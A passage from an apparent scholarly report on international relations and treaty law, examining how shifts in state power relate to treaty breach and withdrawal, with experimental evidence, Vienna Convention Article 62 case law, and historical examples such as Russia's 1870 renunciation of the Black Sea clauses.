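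### Why exit follows a different logic from breach

The evidence on different agreements measures different kinds of power and different kinds of ending.

| Agreement | Power measured against | Change linked to endings | What counts as an ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances | The whole world | A gain or a loss | Mainly violation or abrogation |
| Peace settlements | The former enemy | A shift in the balance between the parties | The return of war |
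| International organizations | Other states in general | A loss | Withdrawal |
| Treaties in general | Not measured | Unknown | Withdrawal |

Bargaining theory predicts that, between two rivals, the side that has gained power will demand more. The result for organizations looks like the opposite. Much of the difference probably comes from what states can do without leaving. In an organization, a rising member can turn its new strength into money, leadership posts and influence over the rules. A rising state can't do this under a peace settlement with fixed terms, so it has to renegotiate, violate the settlement or accept it.

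Investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors, suggest that even lawful exit can follow either a rise or a decline in a state's power. A state that signed from a weak position has the most reason to want new terms, but it may be able to demand them only after gaining on its partner. Yet researchers have linked unilateral termination of these treaties to slowing economic growth.

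Exit and breach also have different consequences for a state. Helfer points out that a state that violates a treaty normally remains a member and keeps its vote and access to information. It may even hide the violation and continue to benefit from other members' compliance. A state that withdraws does so publicly and gives up its seat. Breach is therefore more attractive to a state that wants the others to remain bound, while exit is more attractive to one that wants to change the rules or be free of them. Withdrawal also ends only future obligations, so a state cannot use it to escape responsibility for earlier violations.

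Strong states can change the rules for everyone by withdrawing from a treaty. When governments created the World Trade Organization, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old trade agreement, which had given developing countries special benefits, and joined the new one. Developing countries then had to accept the whole package or lose their trade rights with the two largest markets, so the result depended heavily on power even though nobody had violated anything.

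Exit clauses vary, and negotiators choose them with future changes in mind. Barbara Koremenos, who studied a random sample of 234 agreements for *The Continent of International Law* (2016), explains flexible terms as a way to reduce the risk that a treaty will produce results its members did not expect. If a treaty has a limited duration, for example, its members can renegotiate when it expires. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* applies a similar idea to power. A state that expects to grow stronger has a reason to resist terms that make leaving difficult, because it may later want to use its strength to get a better deal, and its partners have a reason to seek those terms.

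If negotiators act on their expectations about power, easy exits will be most common in treaties whose members expected it to shift. The effect of an exit clause is then as hard to isolate as that of any other term in an alliance treaty.

Helfer describes a trade-off for negotiators. An easy exit encourages states to join and to promise more, but discourages them from investing in an agreement that others may soon leave. A very strict exit clause may keep states from signing, or may push them into violation if they sign and compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

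Some clauses restrict withdrawal when it would be most tempting. A state can normally leave the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which protect the victims of war, a year after giving notice. If it gives notice while at war, the withdrawal takes effect only after peace has been made and the people the conventions protect have been released and sent home.

Most arms control treaties allow a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A government could cite a rival's rapid growth in power as such an event, provided that it is willing to do so publicly and wait out the notice period. A power shift that might otherwise have led to a violation can therefore lead to a lawful withdrawal.

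## Experiments on shifting power and broken promises

In laboratory bargaining games, players who are about to lose power fight more often when they stand to lose more by waiting, as bargaining theory predicts. But they follow the theory only loosely and often do the opposite of what it predicts, whether it predicts fighting or peace. In surveys, citizens disapprove of leaders who break a public commitment, though much less if the leader cites new information.

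Researchers can't assign power shifts at random in historical studies, so a new enemy or government may be the real reason a state broke a treaty. In a laboratory, they can assign large shifts at random, so the players who face one should otherwise be much like those who don't. They can also set each player's exact chance of winning, instead of estimating power from measures such as steel production.

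### When a longer future makes fighting more likely

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested Fearon's model on 72 students. One player proposed how to divide a $1 prize, and the other accepted or rejected the offer. After a rejection, each player paid 20 cents and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize in that period and every later one. The proposer's chance of winning the lottery was 30 percent in the first period and 70 percent from then on, a large shift in power.

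After each period, a computer randomly determined whether the game would continue, with a 70 percent chance in one group and a 30 percent chance in the other. Both groups faced the same power shift, but the declining player was more likely to suffer its effects in the first group.

At 70 percent, fighting immediately is worth about $2.13 to the declining player. Accepting is worth at most $1.56, even if the proposer offers the entire first prize, because later offers will be poor. The declining player should therefore reject every offer. At 30 percent, the declining player should accept any first offer of at least 73 cents.

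Each student played every other student in the session once, then played them all again. In the second set of games, declining players rejected 63 percent of first-period offers when the game was likely to continue and 51 percent when it was not. The theory predicts 100 percent and zero. The difference between the two observed rates is only weakly significant, and in the first set there was almost no difference.

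Many of the rejections in the group with the shorter future occurred because the offers were too low. Proposers there offered 63 cents on average, less than the 73 cents needed for peace. Among offers of at least 70 cents, declining players rejected 61 percent when the game was likely to continue and 35 percent when it was not. This difference is the clearest support for the theory, but because proposers chose their own offers, the comparison is no longer fully randomized.

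The prospect of more bargaining gave the declining player here more to fear from peace, although repeated dealings usually encourage cooperation. A long relationship may therefore do little to protect an agreement if one party expects to be weaker for most of that time.

But Tingley had no group without a power shift, so his experiment can't show how many of the rejections the shift caused.

### Larger and smaller shifts

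In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) varied the size of the shift in power. The players were students at Nanjing Audit University in China. Each game had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player made an offer, and the declining player accepted it or fought. A fight in either stage cost each player 5 tokens, and the winner took all 20 tokens from both stages.

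In the main version, the declining player's chance of winning fell from 80 percent in the first stage to 30 percent in the second. In theory, the declining player would always fight, because fighting at once was worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average and the rising player could offer no more than 10 in the first stage. The rising player had no reason to offer anything in the second stage, when a fight would bring the declining player only 20 × 0.3 − 5 = 1 token on average.

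With a starting chance of 70 percent, fighting at once is worth only 9 tokens. The rising player can offer that much in the first stage, so in theory the players never fight.

The table shows how often declining players fought in the first stage. In every version except the one with the smaller shift, their chance of winning fell from 80 to 30 percent.

| Version of the game | Cost of fighting | Predicted fights | Actual fights |
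|---|---|---|---|
| Larger shift (80% to 30%) | 5 tokens | 100% | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift (70% to 30%) | 5 tokens | 0% | 41.0% |
| Rising player's promise is binding | 5 tokens | 0% | 44.3% |
| Players can chat before each round | 5 tokens | 100% | 28.9% |
| Same two players for all 20 rounds | 5 tokens | 100% | 37.4% |
| Expensive fighting | 9 tokens | 0% | 26.8% |
| Cheap fighting | 1 token | 100% | 71.8% |

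The larger shift raised the rate of fighting by about 16 percentage points. The gap was wider when the rising player had offered all 10 first-stage tokens. In those cases, declining players fought 46.8 percent of the time after the larger shift and 25.1 percent after the smaller one.

These figures still don't compare a shift with no shift. The version with the smaller shift also made the declining player weaker at the start, which gives that player less reason to fight regardless of what happens later. A better comparison would have kept the chance at 80 percent in both stages. The theory predicts peace in that case, because the rising player would still need to make a decent offer in the second stage.

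The players' behaviour shows that the commitment problem was real. In the version with the larger shift, rising players who reached the second stage offered an average of less than half a token. They had announced their second-stage plans in advance, but the declining players were right to ignore these announcements, which had no detectable effect on their decision to fight.

Making the promise binding reduced fighting, but only to 44.3 percent. An enforceable treaty won't prevent a war if its terms are worse than war for one side, and rising players often promised too little. In 42 percent of cases, their two offers totaled less than the 11 tokens the declining player could expect from fighting.

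Chat reduced fighting more than binding promises did, even though the players' messages were not binding. Many pairs seem to have settled on an equal division, either 5 tokens in each stage or 10 in the first and none in the second. An offer of 5 tokens in the first stage led to a fight 66 percent of the time without chat and 31 percent with it.

Playing the same partner in every round also helped. This result probably differs from Tingley's because power reset at the start of each of the 20 rounds, so a declining player cheated by the rising player could take revenge in the next round from a position of strength. In Tingley's game, as in most real rivalries, a player who lost power did not automatically get it back.

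The cost of fighting had the largest effect. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10 tokens in the first stage, only 7.8 percent of declining players fought. This fits the bargaining model.

### Small stakes and cautious players

The players' departures from the theory are less strange than they seem from the percentages. In the version with the larger shift, a declining player could often choose between a guaranteed 10 tokens and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of gaining 15 and a 20 percent chance of losing 5. The gamble is worth 11 tokens on average, but a cautious person might well take the 10.

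The difference of one token was also worth only about three US cents, so a player could act on a sense of fairness, or not bother with the calculation, and lose very little. A government deciding on war has far more reason to calculate carefully, but also more reason to avoid a gamble it might lose, so it is hard to say whether larger stakes would bring behaviour closer to the theory. The experiments are better evidence about what makes fighting more or less likely than about how often states would fight.

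A newer experiment concerns trade, which can enrich both sides while speeding up the power shift between them. Dong and Huang (2026) registered a plan for *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War* in which they predict that moderate economic integration will lead to preventive war. They expect high integration to keep the peace, because the declining side can then threaten sanctions severe enough to restrain the rising one.

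### How citizens judge a broken commitment

Leaders can lose support at home when they go back on their word. This penalty, which political scientists call "audience costs", might help hold an agreement together.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, measured this penalty with 2,226 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. The US president either threatened to send troops if the attack continued or promised to stay out, and then either acted as announced or did the opposite. Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information about American interests, and that military experts agreed with the decision.

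| What the president did | Approval without the explanation | Approval with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and did | 51% | Not applicable |
| Threatened to send troops but stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened to send troops and did | 53% | Not applicable |
| Promised to stay out but sent troops | 41% | 51% |

Approval was 22 percentage points lower for a president who threatened to send troops but stayed out than for one who stayed out as promised. Sending troops after promising to stay out lowered approval by 12 points compared with sending them as threatened. Both penalties disappeared when the president cited new information to explain the reversal. A president who backed down with this explanation was more popular than one who had never made a threat.

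Levy and colleagues took the idea for this explanation from an experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz (2012). In that experiment, 39 percent approved of a president who made a threat and then backed down after citing new information, compared with 33 percent for one who had stayed out from the start, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both experiments suggest that a good reason can protect a leader who backs down, but only the later one provides solid evidence that it can make backing down more popular than staying out.

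The explanation was unusually favourable to the president because military experts in the scenario endorsed the decision and nobody disputed it. A real leader who cited changed circumstances would probably face opponents who called this an excuse. But vaguer justifications can also work. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) reports that both Donald Trump and Barack Obama could reduce the penalty for backing down by saying it was "in America's interest". Even Democrats accepted this from Trump, although they doubted his credibility.

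These experiments concern threats and public statements, and none of the presidents in them broke a treaty. Citizens may judge a president more strictly for breaking a formal commitment to an ally.

### Precise promises and growing threats

In *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo (2025) asked University of Georgia students about an imaginary alliance between the United States and a smaller country. Some versions of the alliance stated precisely when and where the United States had to help, and others did not. The ally's enemy had either rapidly expanded and modernized its forces over five years or kept them much the same.

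Students rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that failing to help would harm America's reputation. A precise treaty raised agreement by about 10 points, and a growing enemy raised it by about 5. Precision also made students more likely to think the United States must keep its promise. The enemy's growth made no clear difference to this, so students didn't see a more dangerous enemy as a reason to break the promise.

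This experiment does not quite test a power shift after signing. The enemy's build-up took place over five years, but the United States had signed the alliance only recently. The shift was also in the enemy's power, not either ally's.

Leppo then told some students that the smaller ally wanted fewer American troops and more control over its own security, while others read that it wanted no change. The first group was less likely to think that the United States would feel bound to defend the ally. An ally that grows stronger and asks for more autonomy may therefore weaken its partner's sense of obligation before anyone breaks the treaty.

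Leppo's main analysis keeps 473 of the 1,162 students who took part. He dropped those who failed an attention check and those whose answers varied least. Some in the second group may have read carefully and not changed their minds, so removing them could exaggerate the effects. He reports that the results had the same direction and statistical significance in the full sample, though some effects differed in size.

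### Leaving an organization or agreement

Opinion on withdrawal depends heavily on party. *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2024) reports four survey experiments conducted in the United States during Trump's first term. Shortly before the 2020 election, 65 percent of respondents preferred to stay in international organizations that sometimes fell short, and 35 percent preferred to leave.

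In two of the experiments, respondents chose between imaginary presidential candidates with randomly assigned policies and personal characteristics. The main analysis covered 1,824 people who passed two attention checks. Candidates who wanted to leave imperfect organizations tended to gain support among Republicans and lose it among Democrats. Voters who dislike an organization may therefore reward their leader for leaving it.

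The other two experiments tested justifications for withdrawal. Support for withdrawal rose when respondents read that it would serve US national interests, mainly because independents changed their minds. Politicians seem to understand this, since more than 90 percent of the justifications for American withdrawals and threats to withdraw over the past century appealed to national interests in some form.

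A withdrawal can also change what citizens think of the agreement. In January 2025, shortly before Trump's second inauguration, Arias and Bassan-Nygate showed Americans different expert forecasts about whether the country would leave the Paris climate agreement. Support for the agreement was lower among people who read that withdrawal was likely, and the effect was strongest among Republicans (*When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, Good Authority, 2026).

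They then contacted some of the same people after Trump announced the withdrawal. Republican support for the agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower than before. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because other events in those weeks could also have changed opinions. In Argentina, news of the American exit had no meaningful effect on support for the agreement, though a possible Argentine exit did reduce it.

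If supporters adopt their leader's view of an agreement, public opinion is a weak guarantee that the leader will keep it. The voters whose disapproval would hurt the leader most may be the easiest to persuade that the agreement was never worth much.

### From survey answers to government decisions

The people in these experiments differ from the public as well as from governments. In Levy and colleagues' sample, 86 percent of respondents were under 44, compared with 44 percent of American adults. The researchers found similar effects in subgroups by sex and education, so the skew may matter little for the direction of their results.

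Experimental results may be harder to apply to leaders and their advisers. Leppo cites research in which officials and ordinary citizens usually responded to experiments in the same direction. Tingley suggests that people with more experience of shifting power might follow the theory more closely than students do, since his players moved towards its predictions with practice. He did not test this on officials.

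Stating disapproval is also very different from deciding to keep a treaty. Respondents lose nothing by disapproving of a president who abandons an invaded country, and they would not have to fight if the president kept the promise. A leader may accept a fall in approval to avoid a war, particularly if the next election is years away.

Leaders can also anticipate the penalty, and Levy and colleagues note that those who expect a severe one will avoid making threats they might have to abandon. But an experiment can describe an imaginary president breaking a commitment that a real president would never have made.

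## The law on fundamental change of circumstances

Changed circumstances very rarely give a state the legal right to leave a treaty, even though voters may forgive a leader who cites new information for breaking a commitment. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, the change must remove something on which the parties based their consent, and it must make their remaining obligations radically different. No rule prevents a power shift from meeting this test, but in practice it almost never will, because a state that has grown stronger usually has the same obligations it accepted when it was weak.

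### Five conditions and two exceptions

Lawyers traditionally call the doctrine *rebus sic stantibus*, Latin for "things standing thus". In the official text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1980), Article 62 begins with a prohibition: a state may not use a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty unless it meets certain conditions. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, which this United Nations body of legal experts completed in 1966, counts five:

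1. The circumstances that changed existed when the parties made the treaty.
2. The change is fundamental.
3. The parties did not foresee it.
4. The original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
5. The change radically transforms the obligations that the parties still have to perform.

A state must meet all five conditions. Munnelly (1989), in *Rebus Redux*, summarizes the legal scholar Toth's definitions of the main terms. For Toth, a change is fundamental if it prevents the treaty from achieving its purpose. It is unforeseen if the parties did not foresee it, even if they could have. A circumstance nobody mentioned can still be essential, because negotiators take some things for granted.

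Toth uses three questions to decide whether a change has radically transformed the obligations. Has performance become essentially different from what the state promised? Has the change excessively upset the balance between what each side gives and receives? Does performance now impose an intolerable burden?

Critics have called the wording too vague. At the Vienna conference in 1968, the Dutch delegate said nobody could know for certain what terms such as "fundamental" and "radically" meant. Schwelb (1969), in *Fundamental Change of Circumstances*, replies that every legal system relies on general terms, such as the "reasonable man" of English law, and that the real problem is whether there is a proper procedure for interpreting them.

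Kulaga (2019), in *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?*, points out that it is also hard to show both that a circumstance was essential and that the parties did not foresee its change. A court will not accept that the circumstance was essential unless it has a visible connection to the treaty's purpose. But if the parties made that connection too explicit, they probably foresaw that the circumstance might change.

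Article 62 has two exceptions, one of which bars a state from using it to escape a treaty that establishes a boundary, including a treaty that transfers territory. The International Law Commission feared that the rule would otherwise become a source of "dangerous frictions". The United States wanted to extend this exception to other treaties on the status of territory, but the conference rejected the proposal by 43 votes to 14, with 28 abstentions. The exception therefore does not automatically cover a lease of a naval base or a right of passage.

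A state also cannot rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty or another international obligation owed to another party. If an arms control treaty limits a state to 100 warships and it secretly builds 200, it cannot cite its new naval strength as a reason to leave.

A state that has become powerful lawfully, through investment and population growth, can at least argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed. The Commission's special rapporteur, Humphrey Waldock, first proposed to exclude any change that the state invoking it had caused or substantially contributed to by its own actions. The Yugoslav member, Milan Bartoš, objected that an agricultural country might industrialize and then need to leave trade treaties made for an agricultural economy. Pakistan later proposed excluding changes that a state had deliberately brought about, but Schwelb reports that this attracted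 little comment, and the exception remained limited to breaches.

### Notice, objections and delay

A state that meets the conditions must still follow the procedure in Articles 65 to 67 before leaving the treaty. It must notify the other parties in writing, explain what it intends to do and why, and normally wait at least three months. It may then go ahead unless another party objects, in which case they must seek a peaceful settlement, for example through negotiation or arbitration. After twelve months without a solution, either side can start a conciliation procedure.

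The conciliators can only make recommendations. Munnelly notes that many delegates at Vienna wanted an international court to have compulsory jurisdiction over these disputes, but they did not get it. In Munnelly's account, termination takes effect if the other party accepts it, if a tribunal approves it, or if the parties still disagree after the state has followed the whole procedure in good faith. Some scholars think the last possibility invites abuse.

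Delay can also defeat a claim. Under Article 45, a state loses the right to invoke a changed circumstance if, after learning the facts, it accepts in words or by its conduct that the treaty remains in force. This makes the claim harder for a state whose power has grown gradually over thirty years, since it will probably have performed the treaty throughout.

If the claim succeeds, the state may end or suspend the treaty. Either step releases the state only from future performance, and rights the treaty has already created survive.

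### An objective rule

Earlier lawyers explained the doctrine by saying that the parties to every treaty without an end date had silently agreed it would lapse if circumstances changed fundamentally. The International Law Commission rejected this as a fiction. It argued that most negotiators never think about such a change, and that if they had, they would probably have dealt with it in some other way. The fiction also made abuse easier, because each government could offer its own version of what the parties had silently agreed.

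The Commission instead described the doctrine as "an objective rule of law", based on equity and justice. It left the Latin name out of the article to avoid invoking the older theory. It also refused to limit the rule to treaties without an end date, because events in the twentieth century had shown that circumstances could change greatly within ten or twenty years.

Some scholars still preferred to look for the parties' intentions. One of them, Oliver Lissitzyn, thought the Commission had not adequately explained its distinction between objective and subjective rules. His criticism was fair, because the fourth condition still requires a judge to decide what the parties based their consent on. But under the fifth condition, even a government that proves both sides assumed a certain balance of power must also show how the change in that balance affected its obligations.

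Changes of government policy divided the Commission more sharply. In 1963 Waldock proposed a clause, later dropped, stating that a change in a state's policies or motives could not count as a fundamental change of circumstances. Roberto Ago of Italy supported it, saying that treaties would be pointless if a new policy were enough to end them. Mustafa Yasseen of Iraq replied that a country could hardly remain in an alliance after a party committed to non-alignment came to power.

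The final commentary accepts that a mere change of policy cannot normally qualify as a fundamental change of circumstances. But some members thought it went too far to say that a policy change could never qualify, and gave the example of an alliance that had become unacceptable to both sides after one government's radical political realignment. Schwelb finds this example unhelpful because two governments that both want to end an alliance can do so by consent.

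At Vienna, the British delegation argued that alliances belonged under a different article. It proposed letting a state leave a treaty with no exit clause if the treaty's character implied a right to do so. The conference's main committee adopted the amendment by 26 votes to 25, with 37 abstentions, and a reworded version is now in Article 56, which requires at least twelve months' notice. A state whose power has changed may therefore have a lawful way out of an open-ended alliance without having to meet the requirements of Article 62. Its exit would count as a withdrawal, even if the change in power was the real motive.

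### What the courts have decided

The settlements of 1815 and 1816 kept certain districts around Geneva outside the customs line of what is now France. In the *Free Zones* case (1932), France argued that the arrangement had lapsed because Geneva had levied no customs duties in 1815, whereas Switzerland had introduced federal ones in 1849. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled against France. France had not shown that the absence of duties at Geneva was the powers' reason for creating the zones, and it had waited too long to complain. The judges expressly left open whether international law included a doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances.

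According to the International Law Commission, France argued that either an agreement between the two states or a competent judge would have to recognize the change, rather than claiming a right to end the treaty alone.

The International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973) concerned a 1961 agreement in which Britain accepted Iceland's 12-mile fishing zone and Iceland agreed that either state could take a dispute about any further extension to the court. In 1971 Iceland announced that it would extend the zone, and it later set the new limit at 50 miles. Britain took the dispute to the court, and Iceland refused to appear.

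Iceland's government had said that circumstances had changed in two ways. First, fishing fleets could catch far more than before, which threatened a country that depended on fish. Second, Iceland had promised to go to court in exchange for Britain's recognition of a 12-mile zone, but such zones had since become widely accepted, so that recognition was no longer worth much.

The court accepted that Article 62 largely reflected customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention. It then applied the fifth condition to the one obligation in dispute. The change must have made performance "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". The condition was not met, because Iceland had promised to let the court settle a dispute about a wider fishing zone and this was such a dispute. The judges held by fourteen votes to one that they could hear the case.

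The judges did not decide whether fishing had changed fundamentally, because better trawlers could not change a promise to take disputes to court. They also said that a state should not enjoy the benefits of a treaty and then drop what it had promised in return. This principle is a serious obstacle for a state that signed when it was weak, took the other side's protection or money, and later became strong.

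**Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros (1997).** In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and announced in 1992 that it was ending the treaty. It cited the fall of communism, the project's declining profitability, new knowledge about environmental damage and new environmental law.

The International Court of Justice rejected the claim, so the treaty stayed in force. Kulaga explains that the treaty set up a joint investment programme, and the judges did not think the old political and economic systems were connected closely enough with that purpose to be an essential basis of consent. They accepted that the project might have become less profitable, but not by enough to radically transform the obligations. They also found that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, since the treaty had provisions for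 adapting to it.

The end of the Cold War transformed the distribution of power in Europe and the political systems of both parties, but this was not enough to release Hungary from a treaty about dams. An ordinary power shift is therefore very unlikely to release a state from a treaty that is not about power.

**Racke (1998).** The European Community suspended trade concessions to Yugoslavia in November 1991, after war broke out there. Racke, a German company that imported Yugoslav wine, had to pay higher customs duties and argued that the suspension was invalid. The European Court of Justice agreed that the customary rule on changed circumstances bound the Community. But because the rule was complex and imprecise, the judges checked only whether the Community's Council had made a "manifest error" in applying it.

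The judges found none. The cooperation had depended on peace in Yugoslavia and on institutions able to carry out the agreement across the country. There was no point in continuing concessions to stimulate trade while the country was breaking up. The judges also held that the detailed procedure in Article 65 was not part of customary law, so the Community did not have to follow it.

Racke is the only one of these four cases in which the argument succeeded. It is a weak precedent for other states, because the Community's own court was reviewing a Community decision by a lenient standard, in a case that Yugoslavia did not bring. It is also hard to reconcile with the Iceland ruling, because the Community's obligation to charge low duties had become pointless but no more burdensome.

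### Suriname and later claims

Most claims of changed circumstances never reach a court. When Suriname became independent in 1975, its former ruler, the Netherlands, promised it 3.5 billion guilders in development aid over ten to fifteen years. Army officers seized power in 1980. On 8 and 9 December 1982 the military authorities arrested sixteen leaders of the protests against them and killed fifteen.

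The Netherlands announced the next day that it was suspending the aid. In a diplomatic note of 16 December, it argued that circumstances in Suriname had changed fundamentally, that neither side had foreseen this, and that the earlier circumstances were an essential condition of the programme. It offered to resume aid if Suriname guaranteed human rights and the rule of law. Suriname answered that the treaty was meant to promote social and economic development, and that its social and economic situation had not fundamentally changed. It also called the suspension unlawful interference in its affairs.

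Munnelly considers the Dutch action a model use of the doctrine, and notes that by 1989 the aid was still suspended and the Netherlands had paid no reparations. The history partly supports this view. Dutch legislators had refused to vote for independence until a Surinamese leader assured them that the country would have a constitution protecting human rights, which suggests those rights mattered to Dutch consent. But it also suggests that the legislators had foreseen the danger. The fifth condition is harder still to meet, because the Netherlands owed the same money as before. The Netherlands' best argument is that paying for development under an elected government is essentially different from supporting a regime that kills its opponents.

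No court ruled on the matter, so it is evidence only of what one government claimed and another resisted. Later claims have had mixed receptions. In 2001 Poland relied on its new constitution to end seven treaties on cultural and scientific cooperation, and Kulaga reports that most of the other states accepted this or did not object. They probably did not consider the treaties important enough to dispute.

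### Whether a changed balance of power can qualify

The International Law Commission came closest to addressing power shifts when it discussed general changes "quite outside the treaty". It concluded that a state could rely on such a change only if the change altered a circumstance on which the parties had based their consent. A power shift is usually a general change of this kind, so it is not expressly excluded, but it must still meet that condition.

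Older doctrine gave states more freedom to leave treaties. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius thought a state could stop performing an agreement that was leading it to ruin. Georg Jellinek and Erich Kaufmann later argued that no treaty could require a state to sacrifice its self-preservation or vital development. Judges in the Iceland case called a version of this doctrine the "traditional view" but did not base their decision on it.

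Even that theory is little help to a rising state, because a country that has just doubled its strength is rarely in danger of ruin. The theory better suits a declining state, such as one that would now face almost certain defeat if it kept its promise to defend an ally. But James Brierly, an English lawyer writing in 1925, thought that unforeseen changes large enough to endanger a state's existence were too rare to matter.

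Hersch Lauterpacht, another leading international lawyer, made the most direct attack in 1933. He wrote that when states had broken treaties in the name of changed circumstances, their survival was obviously not at stake. He said their argument worked only if a change of circumstances included every change in "the constellation of power" that let a state ignore an inconvenient obligation with impunity. Lauterpacht thought this absurd, since it would end a state's obligations as soon as the state could get away with ignoring them.

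Governments have nevertheless made such arguments. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle told the United States that France would leave NATO's integrated commands, citing changes in the world since 1949 and the "evolution of her own situation and her own forces". France also announced the end of five bilateral military agreements. In 2016 Russia suspended a plutonium disposal agreement with the United States, citing, among other reasons, American sanctions and the growth of NATO forces near its border. The United States disputed Russia's assessment. Russia in 1870 and India in 2025 also cited changed circumstances when they stopped honouring treaties.

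Kulaga thinks these claims about vital interests may revive the older theory, but argues that the drafters of Article 62 rejected any version in which a state judges its own case. This is the better reading, because a government's belief that its interests are at stake does not meet any of the five conditions.

### A weaker party that becomes the stronger

Suppose a small coastal state leases a naval base for sixty years, at a fixed rent, to a larger neighbour that is three times as strong. Thirty years later, the small state has industrialized, is twice as strong as its neighbour, and wants the base back.

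| Condition | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The circumstance existed at signing | Met, because the neighbour was much stronger then |
| The change is fundamental | Arguable, because the reversal is large but the base still serves its purpose |
| The parties did not foresee it | Possibly met, if nothing shows that they expected it |
| It was an essential basis of consent | Probably fails, because the neighbour wanted a harbour and the small state wanted rent |
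| It radically transforms the remaining obligations | Fails, because the small state still owes the same harbour for the same rent |

Neither exception applies. A lease does not establish a boundary, and the small state broke no obligation by industrializing.

The fourth condition is hard to meet because an imbalance of power can influence a treaty's terms without being the basis of both parties' consent. The small state may well have accepted a low rent because it was weak, but it would have to prove more than a bad bargain. If the neighbour had obtained the lease by an unlawful threat of force, the treaty would be void under Article 52, whatever happened to the balance of power afterwards. The small state would need evidence of the threat, however. In 1972 Iceland hinted that the Royal Navy had forced it into the 1961 agreement, and the International Court of Justice dismissed this as a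 vague charge without proof.

In bargaining theory, a rising state wants to leave a treaty because its alternative to the treaty has improved. Its obligation under the treaty has stayed the same, so the fifth condition of Article 62, which requires a radical change in the obligation, is not met.

Under a different treaty, the other side would have the stronger claim. Suppose a state promises to defend a weak neighbour, and the treaty gives the neighbour's weakness as the reason. The neighbour then becomes a great power with enemies on three continents, while its protector declines. The balance of power was clearly an essential basis of the parties' consent, and a promise to help in a border war has arguably become a promise to fight a world war. This is probably the strongest case for treating a power shift as a fundamental change of circumstances. But the neighbour could answer that the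 parties must have known its weakness might not last, since they wrote it into the treaty.

Shifts this large are far from typical of those that predict violations. Leeds's wartime study counted any change of more than 10 percent in a state's share of world capabilities as a shift, and a court is unlikely to call a change just over that threshold fundamental. Most of the shifts that help predict a breach would therefore fail as a legal defence of it.

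### A safety valve or a loophole

Such a strict rule may push a state to openly breach an outdated treaty if the other party refuses to renegotiate. The International Law Commission accepted this argument in principle. It defended the doctrine as a "safety-valve" for states that might otherwise act outside the law, and hoped that the possibility of termination would encourage the other party to compromise. Shabtai Rosenne, the Commission's Israeli member, warned in 1966 that "excessive rigidity" in treaties could harm peace.

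Iceland's case gives the objection some support. In 1973 the court rejected Iceland's challenge to its authority, but the ruling did little to preserve the old agreement. Iceland went on enforcing its wider zone against British trawlers, and in 1976 Britain accepted tight limits on its fishing within 200 miles of Iceland.

Opponents of a looser rule reply that it would weaken every treaty, including those that nobody currently wants to break, because a government can nearly always find some change of circumstances to cite. In 1967 the United States said that even the strict version's benefit as a safety valve did not outweigh the danger.

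For power shifts, the reply seems much stronger than the objection. If growing stronger gave a state a legal right to leave, its promises would be even less credible when made, worsening the commitment problem. A looser rule might not even help weak states. Bartoš warned that stronger states would use their bargaining power to insert clauses excluding the doctrine.

Negotiators can do more than judges to deal with changed circumstances. The International Law Commission expected few cases under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties because most modern treaties are short-term, renewable or open to withdrawal on notice. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states cited a greater threat from Russia when they gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Because they used its withdrawal clause, they did not have to prove a fundamental change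 of circumstances. Negotiators can also provide for renegotiation. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 let a party call a conference to reconsider the terms if it believed that changed circumstances had materially affected its naval security.

A state can also remain bound by treaty obligations long after it uses an exit clause. The European Union's withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, took effect in June 2025, but a "sunset clause" protects existing investments for another twenty years. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* considers whether changed circumstances could release a state from that clause and advises that a state may invoke the doctrine only in exceptional circumstances.

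## Four treaties under strain and one that lasted

Russia accepted limits on its Black Sea navy in 1856 and renounced them in 1870, two months after Prussia crushed the French army that had helped impose them. That shift in power explains the timing better than anything else does. Power shifts explain less in three later cases: China's treatment of the Hong Kong declaration, India's suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty and the recent exits from the Mine Ban Treaty. The Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, which limits warships on the Great Lakes, survived a reversal of power between the United States and Britain.

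### Russia and the Black Sea

The Treaty of Paris ended the Crimean War, which Russia had lost to Britain, France, the Ottoman Empire and Sardinia. It opened the Black Sea to merchant ships of every country and closed it to warships. Neither Russia nor the Ottoman Empire could keep a naval arsenal on the Black Sea's shores, and a side agreement limited each to ten small vessels there.

The limits were equal on paper, but the Ottomans could keep a fleet nearby, in the straits and the Mediterranean, and bring it into the Black Sea if war came. Russia had no such option on its southern coast. Two weeks after the peace, Britain, France and Austria signed a separate treaty that made any breach a cause for war.

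By autumn 1870 that coalition no longer existed. Prussia had defeated Austria in 1866 and captured the French emperor at Sedan in September 1870. Prussia, which valued Russia's neutrality, had also let Russia know that it would not defend the Black Sea clauses. On 31 October the Russian foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, signed a circular announcing that the tsar no longer considered himself bound by them.

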